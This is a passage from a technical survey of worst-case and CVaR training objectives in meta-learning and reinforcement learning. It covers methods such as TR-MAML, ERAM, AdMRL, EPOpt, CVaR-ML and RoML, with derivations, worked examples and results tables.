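With five points, TR-MAML lowered the worst error by 28% and raised the mean error by 7%. Both methods drew their training problems in the same way, so the difference in objective probably explains these results. But each method had only three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly even for the worst errors.

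The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. In the hardest version, the model is given one example of each of 20 characters from the same alphabet and must then recognise further examples of them.

| Accuracy, 20 characters, one example each | MAML | TR-MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, mean weighted by MAML's sampling | 99.2% | 92.2% |
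| Training alphabets, equal mean | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Training alphabets, worst | 33.9% | 82.4% |
| New alphabets, equal mean | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| New alphabets, worst | 49.7% | 58.4% |

On the training alphabets, TR-MAML scored 7 points lower than MAML on the mean, which MAML optimises, but 48.5 points higher on the worst alphabet. On new alphabets it scored higher on both measures, which is surprising because TR-MAML is meant to trade mean performance for worst-case performance.

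The explanation is probably how the two methods chose their training problems. MAML drew alphabets in proportion to the number of different 20-character problems each allows, while TR-MAML drew all alphabets equally often. The number of possible problems grows so fast with alphabet size that, under MAML's rule, an alphabet with 40 characters comes up about 2.6 million times as often as one with 25. MAML therefore trained almost entirely on the few largest alphabets, while TR-MAML trained on all 25 alphabets. More varied training should help with unfamiliar alphabets whatever the objective.

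Results from the easier versions support this explanation. With five characters per problem, the larger of those two alphabets would come up only 12 times as often as the smaller, and the mean on new alphabets hardly changed (93.5% for MAML and 93.1% for TR-MAML). The worst alphabet still improved, from 82.5% to 85.3%. With ten characters and one example of each, the mean on new alphabets fell from 85.9% to 83.6%. The Omniglot results can't show how much of the gain comes from the worst-task objective, because they don't include MAML with equal sampling of alphabets.

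### Worst-task training in reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues tested their max-min method on reinforcement learning problems with several rewards. In one problem, an agent had limited time to collect items in a maze with four rooms. One item of the first type was near one exit, and three of the second type were near another. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards collected 0.76 items of the first type and 2.56 of the second. The max-min agent collected 0.96 of the first type and 2.88 of the second.

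Here the worst-task objective did not lower average reward. One policy can collect all four items, so the average and worst-task objectives have the same solution. The average-reward agent had not reached it, which fits the earlier explanation that training can stall before it reaches the best mean. But part of the gain may come from the max-min method's entropy bonus, which also encourages exploration and which the average-reward agent didn't have.

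In a second test, the agent controlled the traffic lights at a crossroads where more cars arrived from the north and south than from the east and west. Each road's reward was the negative of its total waiting time. The lowest return for any road was −2,397 with averaged rewards and −1,455 with the max-min method, which learned weights of 0.43 for the north road and 0.30 for the south. When Park and colleagues fixed the weights at equal values and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened. This is better evidence for the objective itself than the maze result, although the four rewards come from one environment rather than four separate tasks.

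### When one task takes over

The strict worst-task objective depends only on the worst task. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), which applies the objective to language models, reports that a single task can dominate training. Even when the worst task changes, training may cycle between tasks. In the three-action example, an agent that trains only on its current worst task will shift towards action 1 until task 2 becomes the worst, then shift towards action 2, and so on. The average of its policies over time may be close to the coin toss, while its policy at any given moment is far from it.

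One remedy is to give the adversary a reason to spread its weight. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, add an entropy term, so that the adversary minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i V_i(\pi) - \tau H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the mix and $\tau$ controls how much it matters. The adversary's best choice is then to make each $q_i$ proportional to $e^{-V_i(\pi)/\tau}$. The worst task gets the most weight, but every task gets some. Substituting this mix into the formula shows that the policy is now maximising, apart from a constant, a smoothed minimum:

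$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-V_i(\pi)/\tau}\right).$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the lowest task value, and as $\tau$ grows, it approaches the mean. In the ten-task example with $\tau = 20$, policy B scores highest at 67, compared with 45 for A and 40 for C. Under B, the tenth task has 63% of the weight, rather than all of it as with the strict minimum. B remains the best of the three for any $\tau$ between about 4 and 50. Because $\tau$ is in units of return, a value that suits one set of tasks may be useless for another.

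Byeon and colleagues compared their method, ERAM, with GGF-PPO, an earlier method that trains only on whichever reward is worst at each update. The two use the same underlying learning algorithm and differ only in that ERAM adds an entropy term and a second term that prevents sudden changes in the weights. The table gives the lowest return for any road or lane in three traffic-light problems.

| | Average reward | GGF-PPO | ERAM |
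|---|---|---|---|
| 4 roads, even traffic | −2,774 | −1,731 | −1,387 |
| 4 roads, uneven traffic | −4,245 | −3,501 | −2,732 |
| 16 lanes, uneven traffic | −27,499 | −21,663 | −17,334 |

ERAM reduced the worst road's or lane's penalty by a further 20% to 22%. Training only on the current worst case was therefore not the best way to improve the worst case. For small problems, Byeon and colleagues prove that with suitable settings the policy itself, not just its average over time, converges to a solution of the smoothed problem.

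### Noisy estimates of the minimum

An algorithm estimates task values from a limited number of rollouts, so the estimates are noisy and the lowest one is a poor guide to the worst task. Suppose ten tasks all have a true value of 50 and each estimate has a standard error of 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate will average about 35, and the task it belongs to will be random.

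The simplest max-min algorithms have no protection against this problem. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one such algorithm for several agents that share an environment. The algorithm runs the current policy, averages each agent's returns and takes a gradient step for only the agent with the lowest average. When two agents have similar values, noise can switch the direction of training from one update to the next.

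Methods that keep a weight for every task are less sensitive to noise. TR-MAML adds each noisy loss to the task's weight without first picking out the largest. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they tend to cancel over many updates. Collins and colleagues used very small steps for the weights, between 0.00001 and 0.0002. ERAM limits sudden changes with the update

$$q_i \ \propto\ q_{i,\text{old}}^{\,\beta}\; e^{-(1-\beta)V_i(\pi)/\tau},$$

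where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and a higher value gives more influence to the old weights. Byeon and colleagues found that the exact value made little difference unless it was close to 0, where the old weights have almost no influence. The disadvantage of slow updates is that the weights lag behind when a different task becomes the worst.

### Worst tasks outside the training set

The adversary can only choose among the training tasks, which may not include the worst task that the policy meets in use. One response is to let the adversary search a continuous range of tasks instead of a fixed list. Even for the training tasks, low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee low loss on new examples, as the section on costs discusses.

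*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) optimises for the worst task when tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run at a target velocity, whose two components are the task's parameters $\psi$. The paper's method, AdMRL, learns a model of the ant's dynamics and trains a policy inside that model for each new target. An adversary searches for the target whose policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return, so AdMRL minimises the largest shortfall rather than maximising the lowest return.

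The adversary improves its choice by gradient ascent on $\psi$. This is difficult because changing the target also changes the policy, which is itself the result of a long training run. Lin and colleagues avoid having to differentiate through that run. Once training inside the model has finished, the gradient of the return $\hat V$ with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is zero, and it has to remain zero when the target moves slightly. This condition determines how the parameters respond:

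$$\frac{d\theta}{d\psi} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 \hat V}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 \hat V}{\partial \theta\, \partial \psi}.$$

Lin and colleagues compared AdMRL with the same model-based method trained on 20 tasks drawn at random from either a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. The random versions did well on moderate velocities and poorly near the edges of the range. AdMRL's adversary quickly moved to tasks at the edges, and AdMRL had a smaller worst-case shortfall. Its advantage was larger in a set of tasks with 18 parameters, where random sampling is unlikely to find the hardest combinations. AdMRL also had higher average returns than two standard meta-reinforcement learning methods while using far fewer samples, but unlike AdMRL, those methods were not given the reward formula.

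The search also helped beyond the training range. After training on target velocities between −3 and 3 in each direction, AdMRL had a smaller worst-case shortfall than the random versions on targets between −5 and 5. One likely reason is that its model of the dynamics was more accurate for these faster movements. However, AdMRL needs a known formula that describes every task by a few numbers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case performance is hard to define when only a random sample of tasks is available. The search is also limited to the features it can vary, so a search over the ant's target velocity can't find failures caused by a slippery floor.

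## Optimising for the worst share of tasks

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is a compromise between the average objective, which can give a hard task almost no influence, and the worst-task objective, which can depend entirely on a single hard task. The user picks a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and training maximises the mean task value over the worst share $\alpha$ of tasks. With 1,000 equally likely tasks and $\alpha = 0.05$, only the 50 tasks with the lowest values count.

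In symbols, Greenberg and colleagues solve

$$\max_\pi\ \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi), \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_i(\pi) \mid V_i(\pi) \le q_\alpha(\pi)\right].$$

Here $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the task values, so a share $\alpha$ of tasks have values at or below it. These are the *tail tasks*. They depend on the policy, so they change during training.

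In the ten-task example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the tail is the worst two tasks.

| | Worst task | Second-worst task | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Policy B | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Policy C | 40 | 40 | 40 |

B has the highest CVaR, although A has the highest mean and C has the highest minimum. If only part of a task falls in the tail, that task is weighted in proportion. At $\alpha = 0.15$ the tail is the worst task and half of the second-worst, so B scores $(0.1 \times 30 + 0.05 \times 80)/0.15 = 46.7$. C has the highest CVaR when $\alpha$ is below 0.125, B when it is between 0.125 and about 0.27, and A above that.

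When $\alpha = 1$, the tail contains every task and CVaR is the mean. When $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less, the tail lies within the single worst task and CVaR is the minimum. If tasks vary continuously, for example in the amount of rain on a road, CVaR only approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The quantile itself, known as *value at risk*, would be a poor objective because it does not depend on how bad the results below it are. At $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 100 for A and 80 for B, so it favours A, which fails completely on the tenth task.

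Greenberg and colleagues prefer CVaR to the worst-task objective partly because some failures are unavoidable. In some medical treatments, for example, no policy can prevent every death. If one of ten tasks is impossible, CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ still depends on the second-worst task. CVaR has this advantage only while impossible tasks make up less than $\alpha$ of the total. It also ignores improvements outside the tail. If B scored 100 instead of 85 on each of the first eight tasks, its CVaR would still be 55.

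Some authors define $\alpha$ the other way round. In *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (Rufolo, Piga and Forgione, 2025), for instance, $\alpha = 0.9$ refers to the worst 10% of tasks.

### An adversary with a limit

CVaR also has an adversary form. Let $p_i$ be the probability of task $i$ in the task distribution. As with the worst-task objective, the adversary chooses a new mix $q$ that makes the mean as low as possible, but now it can't raise any task's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

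$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_{q}\ \sum_i q_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

Mathematicians call this the *dual form*. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses it for costs, and *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses it for returns.

The two forms agree because the adversary does best by raising the worst task's probability to its limit, then the second worst's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The tasks it raises are the tail tasks, whose original probabilities add up to $\alpha$. Each now has weight $p_i/\alpha$, so the weighted sum is the mean over the tail. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise a task's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.5. Against policy B, it therefore gives half the weight to task 10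 and half to task 9, for a mean of 55.

The dual form shows that both earlier objectives are special cases of CVaR. When $\alpha = 1$, the adversary can't change the task mix, which gives the average objective. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of the rarest task, the adversary can put all the weight on any single task, which gives the worst-task objective. In distributionally robust optimisation terms, $\alpha$ sets the size of the ambiguity set.

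This also gives users a way to choose $\alpha$. Someone who expects that no task will become more than three times as common after training can set $\alpha = 1/3$. In the example, policy A then beats policy B by 70 to 67. Policy B is best when the adversary can raise the tenth task's share to between 37.5% and 80%. This range is slightly narrower than the 34% to 82% in the earlier example, where the adversary could change only the tenth task's share, because here it can also make task 9 more common, which hurts B.

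Unlike the temperature $\tau$ in the smoothed minimum, $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the units of return, but the ranking of tasks does. If one task's designer chose small rewards, that task may stay in the tail however well the policy performs on it. A later section covers one remedy, which is to measure each task's shortfall from a reference return.

### Bad tasks and bad luck

A policy can get a low return because the task is hard or because it is unlucky in an easy one. CVaR over tasks averages out luck within each task before ranking the tasks. *CVaR over episodes* is instead the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of individual returns, each obtained by drawing a task and running the policy once.

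The two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose that on every task, policy D scores 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while policy E always scores 70.

| | CVaR over tasks, any $\alpha$ | CVaR over episodes, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 80 | 0 |
| Policy E | 70 | 70 |

Every task value is 80 for D and 70 for E, so D has the higher CVaR over tasks. But a fifth of D's episodes score zero, so E has the higher CVaR over episodes for any $\alpha$ below two-thirds. A high CVaR over tasks therefore does not rule out rare but severe failures within a task.

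CVaR over episodes is never higher than CVaR over tasks, because an adversary who can make individual episodes more common can also make every episode of a hard task more common by the same factor. So a policy with an episode CVaR of 70 has a task CVaR of at least 70. The reverse doesn't hold, as policy D shows.

The right choice depends on how people use the policy. A household that uses a robot chef every day gets roughly the average result over many runs in its own kitchen, so the task value is a reasonable measure. A patient who has one operation gets a single episode, and a high average over other patients does not make up for a bad outcome.

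Researchers call uncertainty about which task the agent faces *epistemic*, and chance within a task *aleatoric*. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR only to the epistemic part. It takes the expected return in each possible environment and then averages over the worst environments, which is the same as CVaR over tasks. Rigter and colleagues criticise earlier work for averaging out chance in this way, and apply CVaR to the total return instead. In their example, a taxi's most direct route is fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic that day combines with bad luck at the lights.

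They prove that the adversary has one budget to divide between the two kinds of risk. It can multiply the probability of a task by one factor and the probabilities of events within the task by others, but along any possible course of events the product of these factors can't exceed $1/\alpha$. Suppose roads are icy on half of all days and a car skids on 40% of icy days. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the budget is 5. The adversary can double the probability of ice and multiply the probability of a skid on ice by 2.5, so the car always skids. Against policy D, whose tasks are all alike, it would use the whole budget to make bad luck within the tasks more likely.

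Chow and colleagues had already shown that in a single environment, CVaR over episodes equals the expected return when an adversary can change the transition probabilities within a similar budget. The factors by which the adversary changes these probabilities multiply along the episode, so it can't make the largest change at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives a similar result in which the adversary's changes may depend on everything that has happened so far. Optimising CVaR to guard against unlucky episodes therefore also gives some protection against an inaccurate model of the environment, even with only one task.

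### The CVaR gradient in a single task

In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) worked out how to train a policy on CVaR over episodes in one environment. They tested it on Tetris, where the sequence of pieces is random. Clearing one line at a time earned 1 point and clearing four at once earned 16, so building a tall stack was a gamble that could earn more. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR policy had a lower average score than an ordinary policy but a higher average over its worst 5% of games. It learned to avoid deep gaps between columns, which can earn many points but also make the stack dangerously high.

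The method is a policy gradient that trains on only the worst rollouts, which restricts the choice of baseline. Written for whole rollouts, the ordinary policy-gradient update is the mean of $(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{rollout})$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability of the rollout, $R$ is its return and $b$ is the baseline. Any constant $b$ gives the same update, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 and the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over them is therefore zero. The mean over only the worst rollouts need not be zero, because the policy can change their total probability, so the update then depends on $b$.

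The correct gradient follows from a third way of writing CVaR, which Chow and colleagues give for costs. For returns it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{w}\left\{ w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(w - R,\, 0)\right]\right\}.$$

The best $w$ is the $\alpha$-quantile $q_\alpha$. If the policy changes slightly, the best $w$ changes too. But the expression is flat at its maximum, so a small change in $w$ has no effect on it. It is therefore enough to hold $w$ fixed at $q_\alpha$ and differentiate the probabilities of the rollouts:

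$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{rollout}) \mid R \le q_\alpha\right].$$

This is Tamar and colleagues' formula. The quantile now takes the place of the baseline, and no other constant will do in general. Using some other $b$ adds an error of

$$(q_\alpha - b)\ \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{rollout}) \mid R \le q_\alpha\right].$$

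The error can be large enough to reverse the direction of training. In an example from Tamar and colleagues, returns are normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising $\theta$ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true gradient is 1. With baseline $b$, the estimate is $1 - 0.80(\theta - b)$. If $\theta = 2$ and $b = 0$, this is $-0.6$, and training lowers $\theta$ when it should raise it. (The paper's appendix has a sign error here and places the reversal at negative values of $\theta$.) Most returns in the worse half are positive, so with a baseline of zero the update makes these poor rollouts more likely. The better half, which would normally outweigh them, is missing from the data. With the quantile as the baseline, no return in the tail is above the baseline, so the update can only make these rollouts less likely.

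This restriction is serious because most modern algorithms use a *critic*, a second network that predicts returns and serves as the baseline. A critic makes updates much less noisy, but it predicts the mean return from each state rather than the quantile of the total return. Greenberg and colleagues point out that researchers have therefore had to choose between simple, noisy algorithms with the right baseline and better algorithms with biased gradients.

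CVaR over episodes has two further difficulties. First, each update uses only a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts, so with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 200 rollouts, it uses two. Tamar and colleagues more than doubled the speed of learning in this case by simulating a version of Tetris in which bad games were more common and correcting for the difference. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still calls sample inefficiency a significant challenge.

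Second, the best action may depend on the rewards so far, because whether an episode ends up in the tail depends on its total return. An agent that has already collected a large reward can take risks that could leave an agent with no reward in the tail. CVaR over tasks is simpler in this respect because, once the tail tasks are known, the objective is the mean of their expected returns.

### EPOpt: between task risk and episode risk

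*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) applied CVaR to many simulated versions of the same robot. The goal was a policy that would work on a real robot whose exact mass, friction and other properties were unknown. Each combination of properties is a task, and the policy isn't told which one it faces.

Their stated objective is CVaR over tasks, the mean expected return over the worst share $\epsilon$ of simulated robots, but their algorithm ranks individual episodes instead of robots. For each update, it draws 240 robots, runs the policy for one episode on each, and trains on the episodes with the lowest returns. An episode can fall in this group because the robot is hard to control or because that one run went badly. With enough robots, the worst fifth of episodes would all have a return of 0 under policy D and 70 under policy E.

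This may have mattered little in their experiments. A trained policy's returns on any one robot varied mainly with the starting position. For the policy trained with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the 10th percentile of returns on a given robot was close to the mean, so ranking episodes was almost the same as ranking tasks. The difference was probably larger early in training, when results are more erratic.

The table shows results for a simulated one-legged hopper, tested across a grid of masses, frictions and other properties. All the policies except the first were trained on a wide range of hoppers.

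| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hopper with average properties | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All rollouts ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the gain in the mean came simply from training on varied hoppers. Concentrating on the worst 10% of rollouts then more than doubled the 10th percentile while lowering the mean by 5%. Training on the worst 50% did not help, and going from the worst 10% to the worst 5% lowered the mean by a further 6% with almost no gain at the 5th percentile. The grid gives unusual hoppers more weight than the training distribution does, which probably makes the risk-averse policies look better.

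Rajeswaran and colleagues also ran into both practical problems with single-task CVaR. Without a baseline, performance fell quickly once they switched to the worst 10% of rollouts. A baseline fitted only to the tail rollouts worked well, but the gradient was still biased because this baseline isn't the quantile. Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable, because an agent trained only on its worst attempts rarely has a good one to imitate. They therefore trained on all rollouts for the first 100 updates and on the tail for the next 100.

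### Why the bias disappears across tasks

Greenberg and colleagues prove that CVaR over tasks doesn't need a special baseline. Their Theorem 1 gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{rollout}) \mid \text{task } i\right] \,\Big|\, V_i \le q_\alpha \Big],$$

where $b$ can be any baseline that doesn't depend on $\theta$. In words, the gradient is the mean of the ordinary policy gradients of the tail tasks.

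The policy can change how likely a rollout is, but not how likely a task is. For example, a driving policy affects whether a car skids on ice, but not how often roads are icy. As the policy changes, some tasks leave the tail and others enter, but the tail's total probability stays at $\alpha$. Tasks all have value $q_\alpha$ as they cross the boundary, so swapping one for another doesn't change the tail's mean. The term that caused the bias in the single-task case is therefore zero.

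The formula with $w$ leads to the same result. Replace the return $R$ with the task value $V_i$, hold $w$ at the quantile and differentiate:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{V_i \le q_\alpha\}\,\nabla_\theta V_i\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for tail tasks and 0 for the rest. Each $\nabla_\theta V_i$ is an average over all the rollouts in task $i$, good and bad, and so the baseline cancels as usual. In the earlier example with normally distributed returns, an arbitrary baseline caused an error because the better half of the rollouts was missing. If training uses all the rollouts from a tail task, the gradient is 1 whatever the baseline.

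CVaR over tasks works with algorithms that rely on a critic. This is especially useful in meta-reinforcement learning, where simple policy gradients are very noisy.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the return in every task has a continuous distribution, so no single value has positive probability. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure break this condition. Greenberg and colleagues say they assume it to simplify the integrals, and the argument with $w$ doesn't need it. They also assume that task values vary continuously across the space of tasks, so making a robot slightly heavier changes the task value only slightly.

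Their proof also assumes that the tail has a probability of exactly $\alpha$, which fails when many tasks share the same value. Policy A scores 100 on nine of the ten tasks. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its quantile is 100, and all ten tasks are at or below it. The tail should contain only the tenth task and one of the nine tied tasks, but any of the nine could be chosen, and each choice can give a different gradient. The minimum has the same problem whenever two tasks tie for the worst. Ties are most likely when a policy either solves a task completely or fails it completely.

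Theorem 1 also does not remove bias from other sources. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that practical versions of gradient-based meta-reinforcement learning have almost always used biased gradient estimates, even for the average objective. The theorem guarantees only that CVaR adds no further bias, and only if the tail tasks are known.

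### CVaR-ML

Greenberg and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called CVaR-ML (CVaR meta-learning), which works as a filter in front of an existing training method. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ tasks from the task distribution.
2. Run the policy $M$ times in each task and average the returns to estimate its task value.
3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile of the $N$ estimates.
4. Pass all the rollouts from tasks at or below the quantile to the existing method's training step, and discard the rest.

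Step 4 keeps a tail task's rollouts in the data even when luck puts their returns above the quantile. This is the main difference from EPOpt, and Theorem 1 depends on it. In meta-reinforcement learning, a single run can include several episodes in the same task, which gives the agent time to adapt.

Like TR-MAML, CVaR-ML gives more weight to tasks with poor results. TR-MAML builds up its weights over many updates, whereas CVaR-ML sets new weights for each batch and gives every tail task the same weight. The batch has to be large enough for the chosen $\alpha$. The tail must contain at least one task, so with 16 tasks and $\alpha = 0.01$, the algorithm would in effect train on the worst 6%.

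### Identifying the tail from noisy rollouts

Noisy estimates of task values can put the wrong tasks in the tail, just as they can misidentify the worst task. If an algorithm runs the policy only once per task ($M = 1$), as Greenberg and colleagues did in all their experiments, it uses the same return to decide whether a task is in the tail and to train the policy. It is then likely to leave out a tail task's lucky rollouts. CVaR-ML selects the same rollouts as EPOpt in this case, and the baseline matters again.

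Normally distributed returns give an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, returns within each task have a standard deviation of 1, and raising $\theta$ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true gradient is 1. If the baseline is $d$ below each task's true value, the expected gradient estimate is $1 - cd$, where $c$ depends on the number of rollouts and how much the tasks differ.

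| Rollouts per task, $M$ | $c$ if all tasks have the same value | $c$ if task values also have a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With identical tasks and one rollout each, the error is the same as in the single-task case. It shrinks as $M$ grows, and faster when tasks differ, because noise then changes the group only of tasks near the boundary. A good critic also reduces the error by making $d$ small. So the bias may be minor in practice, but Theorem 1 doesn't rule it out.

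Noise changes the objective as well as the gradient. Policy D's value is 80 on every task, so its CVaR over tasks is 80. But if the algorithm estimates each value from one rollout, the worst fifth of its estimates average 0. With 25 rollouts per task they average about 68, still below policy E's 70, and with 100 rollouts about 74. An algorithm that uses too few rollouts therefore selects E, even though D scores higher on the stated objective. Someone worried about disasters within a task might welcome this, but the strength of the effect depends on $M$, not on a deliberate choice about risk.

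Statisticians call this problem *nested simulation*, where each scenario in an outer sample needs its own inner sample to estimate its mean. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) explains that too few scenarios make the result noisy, while too few inner samples bias it. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) covers the related problem of estimating how often a mean exceeds a threshold, and gives a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for $m$ inner samples.

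With a fixed number of rollouts per update, sampling more tasks leaves fewer rollouts for each one. Suppose an update uses 1,000 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the tail is the worst 5% of sampled tasks. One rollout in each of 1,000 tasks gives a tail of 50 tasks, but many of them are there only because their single rollout went badly by chance. Twenty rollouts in each of 50 tasks identify the hard tasks more reliably, but the tail then contains only two or three tasks.

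Rufolo and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty because they work with supervised learning. Their model learns to predict how an unfamiliar mechanical or electrical system will respond to an input, and each task is one set of recorded data. The model's loss on that data can be computed exactly, so only the quantile is uncertain. They prove that training on the highest-loss tasks in each batch never raises the tail loss and converges to a local optimum if the error in the estimated quantile stays below a limit at every update. They call this their most restrictive assumption. The limit is proportional to the learning rate, so smaller steps require more accurate quantile estimates.

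Even a perfect ranking of tasks by difficulty goes out of date as the policy learns. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, describe how a single update can make two tasks swap places. They show that the average error from using the previous policy's losses is at most proportional to the learning rate. CVaR-ML avoids this error by evaluating a new batch of tasks before every update, but these evaluations take a lot of computation.

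### The cost of discarding rollouts

CVaR-ML runs the policy in $N$ tasks but trains on only $\alpha N$ of them. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 95% of the rollouts serve only to locate the quantile. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that this raises the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of $1/\alpha$ compared with training on the mean. The variance is then 20 times as large and the typical error about 4.5 times as large, so matching the precision of training on the mean would take 20 times as many rollouts.

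A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes training noisier and more cautious, so a poor result at a small $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily mean that the objective was wrong. EPOpt's policy trained on the worst 5% had a lower 10th percentile than its policy trained on the worst 10%, perhaps because each update used 12 rollouts instead of 24.

An algorithm would avoid this waste if it could draw tasks directly from the tail, because every rollout would then contribute to training. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the expected gradient would stay the same and its variance would fall by at least a factor of $1/\alpha$. The algorithm would need to predict which tasks are hard before running the policy in them, which their second algorithm, RoML, tries to do.

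## Finding hard tasks and training on them more often

CVaR-ML discards most of its rollouts, and drawing tasks directly from the tail would avoid this waste. Greenberg and colleagues state the exact saving in their Proposition 1. Let $G$ be CVaR-ML's gradient estimate, $\mathcal{D}$ the original task distribution, and $\mathcal{D}_\alpha$ the same distribution restricted to the tail tasks. If the algorithm knows the $\alpha$-quantile exactly, then

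$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_\alpha}[\alpha G] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[G], \qquad \text{Var}_{\mathcal{D}_\alpha}(\alpha G) \le \alpha\, \text{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}(G).$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.05$ and that one component of the tail tasks' gradients has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A task drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ contributes 20 times its gradient with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 39. A task drawn from the tail always contributes its gradient, so the mean and variance are both 1. The variance falls by a factor of 39 rather than 20 because the number of tail tasks in an ordinary batch also varies by chance. CVaR-ML avoids this variation by keeping the same share of every batch, so its variance is closer to 20 times that of sampling from the tail.

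No one knows the tail tasks in advance, so RoML (Robust Meta RL) learns a sampler that produces them more often.

### How RoML adjusts its sampler

RoML needs tasks that differ in measurable ways, such as rainfall or a robot's mass. The user chooses a family of distributions $\mathcal{D}_\phi$ over these numbers, in which some value $\phi_0$ gives the original distribution. RoML then adjusts $\phi$ with the *cross-entropy method*, an older technique for simulating rare events. The best $\phi$ is the one that brings $\mathcal{D}_\phi$ as close as possible to the tail, as measured by the KL divergence. This amounts to fitting the distribution to the tail tasks by maximum likelihood:

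$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{V_z \le q_\alpha\}\,\log \mathcal{D}_\phi(z)\right].$$

Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a share $\nu$ of the batch from the original distribution and the rest from $\mathcal{D}_\phi$.
2. Run the policy once in each task and train on all the rollouts.
3. Give each task $z$ from the sampler the weight $w(z) = \mathcal{D}_{\phi_0}(z)/\mathcal{D}_\phi(z)$, and each task from the original distribution a weight of 1.
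4. Use the weights to estimate the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the original distribution. Find the unweighted $\beta$-quantile of the batch too, and take the higher of the two as a cutoff.
5. Refit $\phi$ to the tasks at or below the cutoff, using the same weights.

To see what the weights do, suppose that rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and that returns fall as rain increases. Let $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0$, with batches of five tasks. In the first batch, rainfall is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0. The sampler hasn't changed yet, so every weight is 1 and both quantiles select the wettest task. Refitting the exponential distribution sets its mean to the weighted average rainfall of the selected tasks, so the sampler's mean rises to 2.

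The second batch comes from this wetter distribution.

| Rainfall | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.21 | 29% |
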